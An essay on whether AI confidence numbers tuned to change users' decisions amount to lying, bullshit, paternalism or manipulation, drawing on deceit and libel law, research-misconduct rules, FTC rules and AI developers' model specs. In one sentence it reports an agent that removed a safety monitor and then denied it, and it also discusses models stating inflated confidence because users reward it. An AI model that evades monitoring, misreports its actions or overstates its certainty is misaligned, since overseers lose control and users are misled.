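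However, the task was unusually easy to learn. The AI's confidence in its right and wrong answers differed so much that an ideal observer could have told them apart 97% of the time, and participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. A doctor, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. People also find some reversible rules hard to reverse. Many of the participants who saw a scale that ran backwards never learned to use it, although anyone who knew it ran backwards could have read it perfectly.

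The objection therefore succeeds for most users, at least until someone tells them the formula. It is weaker for an auditor who later gets the formula, because she could use it to recover the estimates from an old log of what appeared on the screen. With a two-valued or constant display, the log would not be enough, and she would need the company's own record of its estimates, if it had kept one.

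### Ranking the person, the wrong and the damage to trust

Two people's characters are easiest to compare when they do the same thing. Suppose two designers both know that their screen shows 87% for an estimate of 72%. One would gladly show the true figure if it worked as well, and the other wouldn't bother to change it. The second seems worse, which supports Frankfurt, but only by showing that indifference makes a liar worse. The first designer is harder to compare with someone who has no idea whether 87% is accurate, because that person's fault is neglecting to find out rather than going against a belief.

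People's judgments of character seem to depend on motive too. In *That's BS!* (Cole, McIlwee and colleagues, 2020), people read short stories and rated the characters' warmth, competence and morality. Liars and malicious bullshitters got the worst ratings. Whether a good motive excuses choosing a confidence number for its effect is a separate question.

Lying usually seems to wrong the hearer more than bullshit does. Frankfurt notes that people tend to shrug at bullshit but feel violated by lies, and he leaves readers to work out why. The reason may be that a liar tries to give you a particular false belief, while a bullshitter may not care what you believe. The user therefore has a stronger personal complaint about rule B's 82% than about its 95%, because only the 82% has to mislead her to work. But a doctor could be harmed more by a constant 95% whose designer never thought about her beliefs,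 so the more personal wrong isn't always the more harmful one.

Damage to trust can spread beyond the company responsible. Kotzee makes the familiar point that lies work only because most people are honest most of the time, and if everyone lied, nobody would listen. In the same way, 87% influences a doctor because she assumes that such numbers are real estimates. Webber asks how far we can still trust a particular speaker, but a doctor rarely knows who chose a display rule, so one scandal could make her doubt other companies' numbers too. If the company had used a reversible rule, it could publish the formula so that people could work out what its old numbers should have been, whereas a company that had never looked at the estimates would have no such formula to publish.

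## How do law, research ethics and AI developers rank the two failings?

People who make false statements often say they didn't know the truth, so courts and regulators have long had to decide how much that excuses. If only a knowing falsehood counted, a company that never compared its 87% with its system's estimates would be safer than one that did. English judges, the US Supreme Court and American research regulators have all responded with rules that cover indifference to the truth as well as knowing falsehood, but they don't mean quite the same thing by indifference. Most of these rules are older than AI confidence numbers, so applying them to those numbers takes some guesswork.

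### Deceit

In the 1880s, a company planning to run trams in Plymouth had Parliament's permission to use horses, but it needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, to use steam. Its directors assumed they would get that consent, so they told investors in a prospectus that the company had the right to use steam. The Board mostly refused, and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit.

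In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against an investor who had sued a company's directors for deceit. It held that deceit requires actual fraud, which a claimant can prove by showing that the defendant made a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or "recklessly, without caring whether it be true or false." The directors had been careless, but they believed what they wrote. The Lords held that carelessness may be evidence of fraud but isn't fraud in itself.

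Lord Herschell, who set out the test for deceit in *Derry v Peek*, thought that recklessness was a way of lacking belief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't honestly believe it. The mental element is therefore the absence of honest belief. Liars and Frankfurt's bullshitters both lack honest belief in what they say, so English law holds them equally liable.

The word "careless" can be confusing here because it can mean either not caring or not taking care. Four years earlier, in the Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, Lord Justice Cotton had used it in the first sense when he said that deceit covers people who made statements "careless whether they were true or not". Lord Diplock later separated the two senses in *Horrocks v Lowe*, a slander case about a councillor's speech. In the passage quoted in Alexi's *The law of qualified privilege*, he says that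 the law treats someone who publishes a falsehood without considering or caring whether it is true as if he knew it was false. But he adds that a person who arrives at a sincere belief carelessly, impulsively or irrationally is not indifferent to the truth.

Briciu distinguishes carelessness from indifference in nearly the same way, but thinks careless people can be bullshitting too. On his account, the mother who sincerely repeats a false story about vaccines is bullshitting, though she couldn't be guilty of fraud under *Derry v Peek*.

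*Edgington* suggests that a confidence number can be a false statement of fact even if it is only an opinion. Lord Justice Bowen held there that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, so a person who misdescribes what he thinks or intends has misstated a fact. By the same reasoning, a company that presents 87% as its system's estimate when the estimate is 72% has misstated a fact, even though the diagnosis itself is uncertain. The claimant would also have to show that the company meant people to act on the number, which is easy to show when the number was tuned for its effect, and that acting on it caused a loss.

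The company that knew about the 72% would have no honest belief to rely on. The company that found its 87% by trial and error is a harder case. If its designer says she never considered whether the number was accurate, she has more or less described recklessness. But if she says she assumed a number that worked so well must be about right, she has described an honest belief, and *Derry v Peek* protects her even if the belief was foolish.

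Parliament found that protection too generous for company prospectuses. In 1890 it made directors pay compensation for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them.

### Libel of public officials

In 1960 the *New York Times* printed a civil rights advertisement that contained several errors, including a claim that the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had padlocked a college dining hall. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement didn't name him. He won $500,000 in an Alabama court.

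In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a damages award and held that a public official can't get damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or acted "with reckless disregard of whether it was false or not" (quoted in Teaching American History's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan*). Despite its name, actual malice doesn't require ill will, and a factual error alone doesn't prove it.

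This rule also treats indifference like knowledge, but the justices understood recklessness narrowly. Nobody had checked the newspaper's own files, which held stories that contradicted the advertisement. The U.S. Supreme Court called this negligence at most, because it looked at the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. In *St. Amant v. Thompson*, in 1968, the Court added that publishers are reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement.

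A company is in much the same position as the newspaper if its software records an estimate of 72% each time it displays 87%. If the people who chose the 87% never opened those records and never doubted the number, a court applying this standard might well clear them, so the standard restores some of the advantage of not checking. Frankfurt would still call them bullshitters, and perhaps purer ones than someone who had doubts.

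The justices were lenient because they feared that people would stop criticising officials if an honest mistake could ruin them. A company that exaggerates the odds of a diagnosis doesn't need that protection, so that leniency is a poor model for confidence numbers. Libel law would apply only if the number damaged someone's reputation, for example if a screen gave an 87% probability that a named mayor had taken bribes.

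A failure to check can still help prove recklessness. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), a magazine had accused a university's athletic director of helping to fix a football game. The trial judge let jurors consider how reliable the magazine's sources were and how carefully it had checked the story. He later held that the evidence amply supported a finding of reckless disregard.

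### Research misconduct

American rules on research misconduct also treat indifference and knowledge alike, and regulators recently had to choose a definition of indifference. The US health department (HHS) rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in research that its Public Health Service funds. According to ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026), the rule took effect on January 1, 2025, and institutions must apply it to any allegation they receive on or after January 1, 2026.

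A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The 2005 regulations left those words undefined. As Foley's *Research Misconduct* explains, acting recklessly now means acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism." The draft had said "without proper caution despite a known risk". The final wording is closer to *Derry v Peek* because it describes the person's attitude rather than a failure to take care. Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations* traces the new wording to an administrative judge's 2018 decision in *ORI v. Kreipke*.

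The phrase "known risk" makes this narrower than deceit. A scientist who has never suspected that her figures might be false isn't reckless, even if she has no real belief in them. Someone who tunes a confidence number could rarely use that defence, because anyone who picks numbers for their effect should realise they may not match the estimates.

The other two terms are "knowingly", which means with awareness of the act, and "intentionally", which means with the aim of carrying it out. Neither definition mentions falsity, so a researcher who deliberately runs her data through a display rule has acted intentionally, whatever she thinks of the result. The argument would be about whether her report misrepresented the research.

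The Stanford team showed its participants altered confidence numbers, but it published the formula and called the advice uncalibrated, so readers of its paper knew what it had done. A hospital researcher might instead copy confidence numbers from a commercial system into a paper and call them the system's estimates. She is reckless if she knows the vendor may have tuned them and doesn't care, but she has made an honest error if she believes they are estimates.

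Indifference may still bring a lighter penalty. When deciding on a penalty, HHS can consider whether a researcher acted knowingly or only recklessly, although either is enough for a finding of misconduct.

### Advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive advertising, mostly doesn't ask what an advertiser was thinking. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC requires advertisers and their agencies to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. Its guide for businesses says this means objective evidence, and that an advertiser must have at least as much of it as the advertisement claims. An advertiser who says two out of three doctors recommend a painkiller therefore needs a reliable survey that found this.

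This rule doesn't rank the two failings. An advertiser who knows that a claim is false breaks it, and so does one who never asked, because neither has evidence for the claim. A sincere believer without evidence breaks it too. Even a true claim breaks the rule if the company had no reasonable basis for it when the advertisement ran. Of these institutions, the FTC comes closest to Frankfurt's point that bullshit can be true, although its rule doesn't consider anyone's attitude to truth. Edwina couldn't defend her diet pill commercial by saying that she never found out whether the pill was safe.

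To substantiate a figure of 87%, a company would need records from before the launch showing that about 87 in every 100 recommendations marked 87% were right. A trial in which doctors made better decisions with the display would support a different claim, that the display improves decisions.

The rule covers advertising, and a number on a hospital screen normally isn't an advertisement, though a brochure that promises accurate confidence scores is. The FTC also looks at whether a claim is material, meaning important to a customer's decision to buy or use the product. The calibrated display that shows 80% for estimates of both 70% and 90% would probably pass, because the company could prove that 80% of those recommendations were right.

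| Rule | Mental element | Indifference compared with knowledge | The company that never checked its 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit (England) | No honest belief in the statement | Equal | Liable, unless it honestly believed the number |
| Libel of public officials (US) | Knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard | Equal in wording, but only with serious doubts | Probably not liable if nobody had doubts |
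| Research misconduct (US health department) | Intent, knowledge, or indifference to a known risk | Equal for a finding, perhaps less for the penalty | Guilty if it reported the number as a research result and knew the risk |
| Advertising substantiation (US) | None | No difference | In breach if it advertised the number |

The last column assumes that the number is false and that the rule's other conditions are met, such as a loss for deceit or a damaged reputation for libel.

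### How people judge lies and bullshit

Ordinary people don't seem to see lying and bullshitting as equally bad. Dolan writes that people often judge bullshitters less harshly than liars because bullshitters aren't trying to hide a particular truth. Cole and colleagues ran two studies comparing liars with bullshitters and a third comparing bullshitters who meant harm with bullshitters who didn't. Participants rated liars and malicious bullshitters worst. The consequences of what the characters said had mixed effects on the ratings, so the harm done doesn't fully explain why people dislike liars more.

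This leniency might weaken the legal rules in practice, leading to different verdicts for lying and bullshit even though the rules' wording treats them alike. A judge or juror in a deceit case has to decide whether the defendant honestly believed a statement, and someone who finds bullshit fairly harmless may be more willing to conclude that the defendant did. None of these experiments tested this.

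Some evidence also suggests that the leniency is a mistake. In Petrocelli's experiments, warnings about bullshit often protected people less well than warnings about lies did. Petrocelli and colleagues were looking for a *sleeper effect*, in which a message becomes more convincing over time because people remember it but forget why they distrusted its source. Dolan also describes a 2023 study by Petrocelli's group on how untrustworthy sources affect consumers over time, in which people read an advertisement for a fictional gluten-free pizza.

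If this holds outside the laboratory, a doctor might remember the 87% but forget hearing that the company chose it for its effect. She would be less likely to forget hearing that the company had lied. This is an argument for penalising bullshit and lying equally, even though people don't resent them equally. The argument is tentative because the studies used pizza advertisements and trivia rather than diagnoses.

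### AI developers' rules

Developers of language models publish their own honesty rules, which apply most directly when a model states its confidence in words. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

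A model that estimates 70% and writes 82% fails that standard. So does a model that writes 82% without drawing on any estimate, because it isn't truthful about its uncertainty either. The value, as summarised, covers both failings and doesn't rank them.

Another part of the Spec comes closer to a rule against bullshit, because it concerns why a model says something. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A model that writes "95% sure" because people reward confident answers would break this rule even if 95% happened to be right. Newsroom America describes a narrower rule, under which a model shouldn't take a one-sided perspective merely because it guesses the user would like it. On that reading, the rule might not cover confidence numbers at all.

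OpenAI has also ranked some failings indirectly, by making some rules easier to override than others. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, while context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version. A model therefore needed explicit permission to lie, but it could leave out its doubts because a user seemed to want a short answer. This ranks lying as worse than silence about uncertainty. It doesn't settle how bad it is to make up a confidence number, which goes beyond silence but, if the model has no estimate, falls short of lying.

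*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A rule of action works well against lies, because someone can point to the false statement. Frankfurt's complaint about bullshitters was largely about character, since he feared they would lose the habit of attending to the facts. A developer trying to shape a model's character therefore has more reason to treat indifference to the truth as a fault, even when the model's statements turn out to be true.

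OpenAI's rules cover manipulation separately. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves these commitments unchanged. In the new version, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The designer of rule B does something similar when she decides that the user should follow the 70% recommendations and raises the number until the user does. To follow this warning, a model could report 70% and add that it is usually right more often than the user in such cases.

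These documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Even if a model is perfectly honest, the user may see a different number from the one it reported. The model could report 70%, and a hospital's software supplier could apply a display rule that shows the doctor 82%. OpenAI's commitment on manipulation would cover this only if a twelve-point exaggeration counts as manipulation.

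## Does it matter that the number was chosen to help the user?

Most of Frankfurt's bullshitters want something for themselves. The Fourth of July orator wants to look patriotic, and the advertiser wants a sale. A designer who raises an AI's stated confidence from 70% to 95% may only want a doctor to make the right decision. Perhaps a designer who cares enough about the doctor's success doesn't need to care whether the number is accurate.

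### The case for a helpful falsehood

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) call this kind of design benevolent deception, which they define as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They complain that researchers have concentrated on eradicating malicious deception and ignored the useful kind.

A defender of tuned numbers could argue that people often stick to their own answers when the advice is better, and that raising the number above its accurate value offsets this bias. This is why the Stanford researchers could call theirs a nudge. On this view, the doctor looks at the screen because she wants the right diagnosis, and she cares more about that than about knowing exactly how reliable the AI is. If someone explained this trade-off to her afterwards, she might well approve.

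In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should take advice but not why they should. A doctor might agree that her colleagues ignore the AI too often and still switch off the adjustment to its confidence numbers for herself. Asking her first would seem more respectful, but Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that it is sometimes right to interfere with another person's inquiry for her own good.

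The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended this idea, *epistemic paternalism*, in 1991. His best-known example is a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury, such as the defendant's past crimes, to help the jurors reach the correct verdict. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (Aird, 2022) quotes Ahlstrom-Vij's definition. The practice must interfere with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, do so without consulting them, and be meant to make them "epistemically better off", which usually means giving them more true beliefs.

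A tuned number clearly meets the first two conditions if nobody tells users it was tuned. Whether it improves their beliefs is less clear, because they get more diagnoses right but have a false idea of how likely each one was. Goldman's judge withholds information from jurors but tells them nothing false. Bernal and Axtell (2020) also point out in *Epistemic Paternalism* that jurors accept, when they take on the role, that some information will be kept from them. The calibrated display that shows 80% for estimates of both 70% and 90% is the most like the judge, because it only withholds the difference between the two estimates.

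### Whose good, and who decides?

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why improving someone's beliefs is valuable. One answer is that true beliefs make people's lives go better. But false beliefs sometimes do that too, so a paternalist who gives this answer can't object in principle to placebos, or to a government that exaggerates the dangers of drugs, if the falsehood does people good. The other answer is that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. Bullock finds it implausible that this alone could justify interfering with a competent adult.

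A designer who defends 95% by pointing to healthier patients has given the first answer. That may be a good defence, but it is the same one used for placebos, and the designer who makes it gives up the claim to be improving what the doctor knows. Bullock says that patients must be deceived for a placebo to work. Similarly, rule B, the stretched display in the earlier example, stops helping its user once she learns what its numbers mean.

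Teachers sometimes deceive pupils for a better reason. In one of Bullock's examples, they present Newton's mechanics as a complete account of motion because this makes quantum mechanics easier to learn later. The quantum mechanics course then corrects the falsehood, but nobody plans to correct the 95% figure.

Benevolence is also hard for outsiders to verify. Aird, who writes about misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic, argues that only governments and large companies have the power to practise epistemic paternalism widely, and that they are the least suited to it. Goldman was more wary of paternalism by powerful institutions than by individuals. A supplier of medical software has less power than a government, but it probably earns more when doctors use its product more. A designer who always shows 95% to increase use could claim to be helping overcautious doctors, just as a well-meaning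 designer would.

### Manipulation with good intentions

Even if the designer's motives are good, she may still be manipulating the doctor. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. On his account, a person acts manipulatively if he

- uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and
- disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so.

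When the AI's estimate is 70% and the user is right 65% of the time on her own, her reason to follow the recommendation is that the AI is more likely to be right. A display could show her that. Rule B instead shows 82%, which gets her to follow the advice without showing her why she should. Klenk's definition covers well-meaning nudge designers. They may care a great deal whether people have good reasons to do what the designers want, but they choose the most effective method regardless of whether it reveals those reasons.

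Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because readers took "careless" to mean lazy, and many manipulators plan meticulously. This brings his account close to Frankfurt's, since the manipulator doesn't choose his method for the reasons it reveals, much as the bullshitter doesn't choose his words for their truth. A manipulator can still use good arguments, just as a bullshitter can say something true. Klenk's example, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who argues rationally only because she thinks it will win her the election. A designer does much the same if she leaves an estimate of 90% unaltered only because it already has the effect she wants.

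Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the designer would have chosen the same method if it hadn't revealed any reasons. The procedure in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* fails this test, because it scored only people's final answers and so would have produced the same numbers either way. If those numbers did help people absorb the information, as the designers suggested, that was a side effect of fitting them to the scores. Nizri and colleagues' correction for how people perceive probabilities should pass, since it is meant to leave the user with the system's real estimate.

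The definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary sales pitches, as well as parents who use whatever works to get small children to do things. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. So even if a tuned number is manipulative, a defender can still say that it does more good than harm, though whether it does depends on who reads it.

### A second doctor

Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that a patient has a certain infection and recommends a drug. Treating a patient who has the infection is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The expected value of treating is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so doctors should treat. But most doctors who use the system are overcautious and won't treat unless the screen shows at least 90%. So the designer makes the system show 95%, and these doctors' patients do better.

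A second doctor has a patient with weak kidneys, for whom unnecessary treatment would cost 4. If p is the probability of infection, she should treat only when

p − 4(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 0.80

Treating her patient is worth −0.50 at the real estimate of 70%, but it appears to be worth 0.75 at the displayed 95%, so she treats.

| Screen shows | Most doctors | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Don't treat: 0 | Doesn't treat: 0 |
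| 95% | Treat: +0.40 | Treats: −0.50 |

The second doctor reasoned correctly. She knew how harmful a mistake would be, worked out the right threshold and applied it to the number on the screen. The accurate number would have kept her patient safe. No single number would work for every doctor, because most need to see at least 90% and she needs to see 80% or less.

The 95% display improves the average outcome unless more than 44% of the doctors are in her position, so a designer who looks at average results may never notice that it harms her. The designer can sincerely want users to succeed and still keep a display that harms two out of every five doctors.

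Better data on users' behaviour wouldn't necessarily help. A doctor who refuses to act below 80% may be overcautious, or she may have a patient for whom 80% is the right threshold. Her choices look the same either way, but raising the number to correct for overcaution would mislead her if the threshold is right. The Stanford researchers fitted one curve for all users. They suggested choosing a different loss function for high-risk settings, which would help if every patient in a clinic were at high risk, but not if only a few were. They also noted that a designer who knew exactly how an individual uses advice could correct that person's biases. But the designer would still need to know how much a mistake would harm the patient.

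### The same number in other decisions

A doctor may also use one number for several purposes. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that interfering with evidence to give someone one true belief may damage their other beliefs. In his example, Mustard wants Peacock to believe, correctly, that Wadsworth committed a murder. He fears Peacock is prejudiced against Scarlett, so he doesn't tell her that Scarlett left the mansion that evening. Peacock correctly identifies the murderer but doesn't realize that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. She would have realized it if she had known that Scarlett left, because she already knew about Scarlett's job in insurance and her gambling debts. To avoid this, Mustard would have needed to know what else Peacock knew.

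The designer of a confidence display has the same problem whenever a doctor gets new evidence. Suppose a laboratory test that the AI hadn't used comes back negative, and that a negative result is four times as likely in patients without the infection as in patients with it. A doctor who starts from 70% should lower the probability of infection to 37%, while one who starts from 95% lowers it only to 83%. The second doctor would still treat her patient, even though the patient probably doesn't have the infection.

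Tuning can also do harm after users discover it. Suppose the system has equal numbers of patients with estimates of 70% and 95%, and shows 95% for all of them. Doctors who follow up their patients will eventually learn that these recommendations are right 82.5% of the time. Most of the doctors need at least 90% to treat, so they will stop treating both groups, including the 95% patients they would have treated if they had seen the original estimates. The second doctor needs only 80%, so she will keep treating both groups, including the 70% patients, for whom the drug does more harm than good on average.

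Their distrust may also spread to other companies' numbers. Collins similarly argues in a blog post that people deceived in one laboratory experiment will be less trusting in later ones and behave differently.

### What each remedy fixes

A hospital could require the designer to disclose the tuning, limit how far the number may differ from the estimate, or have her show the actual estimate with a separate recommendation. These remedies address different parts of the complaint.

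| Remedy | Ends the concealment? | Makes the number accurate? | Shows users their reasons? | Protects the second doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the tuning | Yes, if users understand it | No | Not by itself | Only if she can work out the estimate |
| Limit the departure | No | More nearly | No | Largely |
| Show the estimate and a separate recommendation | Yes | As accurate as the estimate | Yes, if the recommendation explains itself | Yes |

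Disclosure removes the concealment that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit requires. It doesn't necessarily end the paternalism, because people may know about a practice without having agreed to it, as Pang (2024) notes in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*. It also doesn't rule out manipulation, which Klenk thinks can be quite open. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel.

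A notice saying only that the designer has adjusted the numbers wouldn't help the second doctor much either. She would know not to trust the 95%, but she couldn't work out that the estimate was 70% unless she had the formula and it was reversible. Disclosure may also reduce the benefit to the other doctors, since Li and colleagues' participants began to reject good advice when they learned that the numbers were distorted. The hospital could get each doctor's consent by offering a choice between adjusted and plain numbers, but Ahlstrom-Vij's argument suggests that many who need the adjustment would turn it down.

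Suppose the hospital instead requires the displayed number to be within five percentage points of the estimate. For an estimate of 70%, the screen can show at most 75%, and the second doctor won't treat. In other cases she may still treat when she shouldn't, but never when the estimate is below 75%, so her expected loss is at most 0.25 per patient. But the overcautious doctors won't treat at 75% either, so in this example the limit that protects her also removes the whole benefit of tuning. The limit also has to apply to each number separately, because the calibrated 80% display would meet any limit on average error. And a designer who obeys the limit may be as indifferent to accuracy as before, with less room to act on that indifference.

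With the last remedy, the screen shows 70% next to the message "We suggest treating, unless this drug is risky for your patient." The second doctor can see that 70% is too low for her. The others get a clear suggestion without a false number. Rule B helped its user only by getting her to follow the right recommendations, and a designer can openly ask her to do that.

In her chapter on expert advice in Bernal and Axtell's collection, Marion Vorms warns that experts can exceed their role by imposing their own values on the people they advise. Any recommendation to treat at 70% includes a judgment about how bad unnecessary treatment is. The doctor can see this judgment and disagree with it if the designer puts it in a separate sentence, but not if the designer builds it into the probability.

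The designer could still write that sentence purely for its effect, for example by testing 20 wordings and keeping the one that most doctors obey. By Klenk's definition, that would again be manipulation. It would be better to give the actual reason, for example that treatment at 70% helps more ordinary patients than it harms. Some overcautious doctors might still see the 70% and refuse. The Stanford experiments compared altered numbers with plain ones, so they didn't test whether an honest number with a good explanation would have worked as well.
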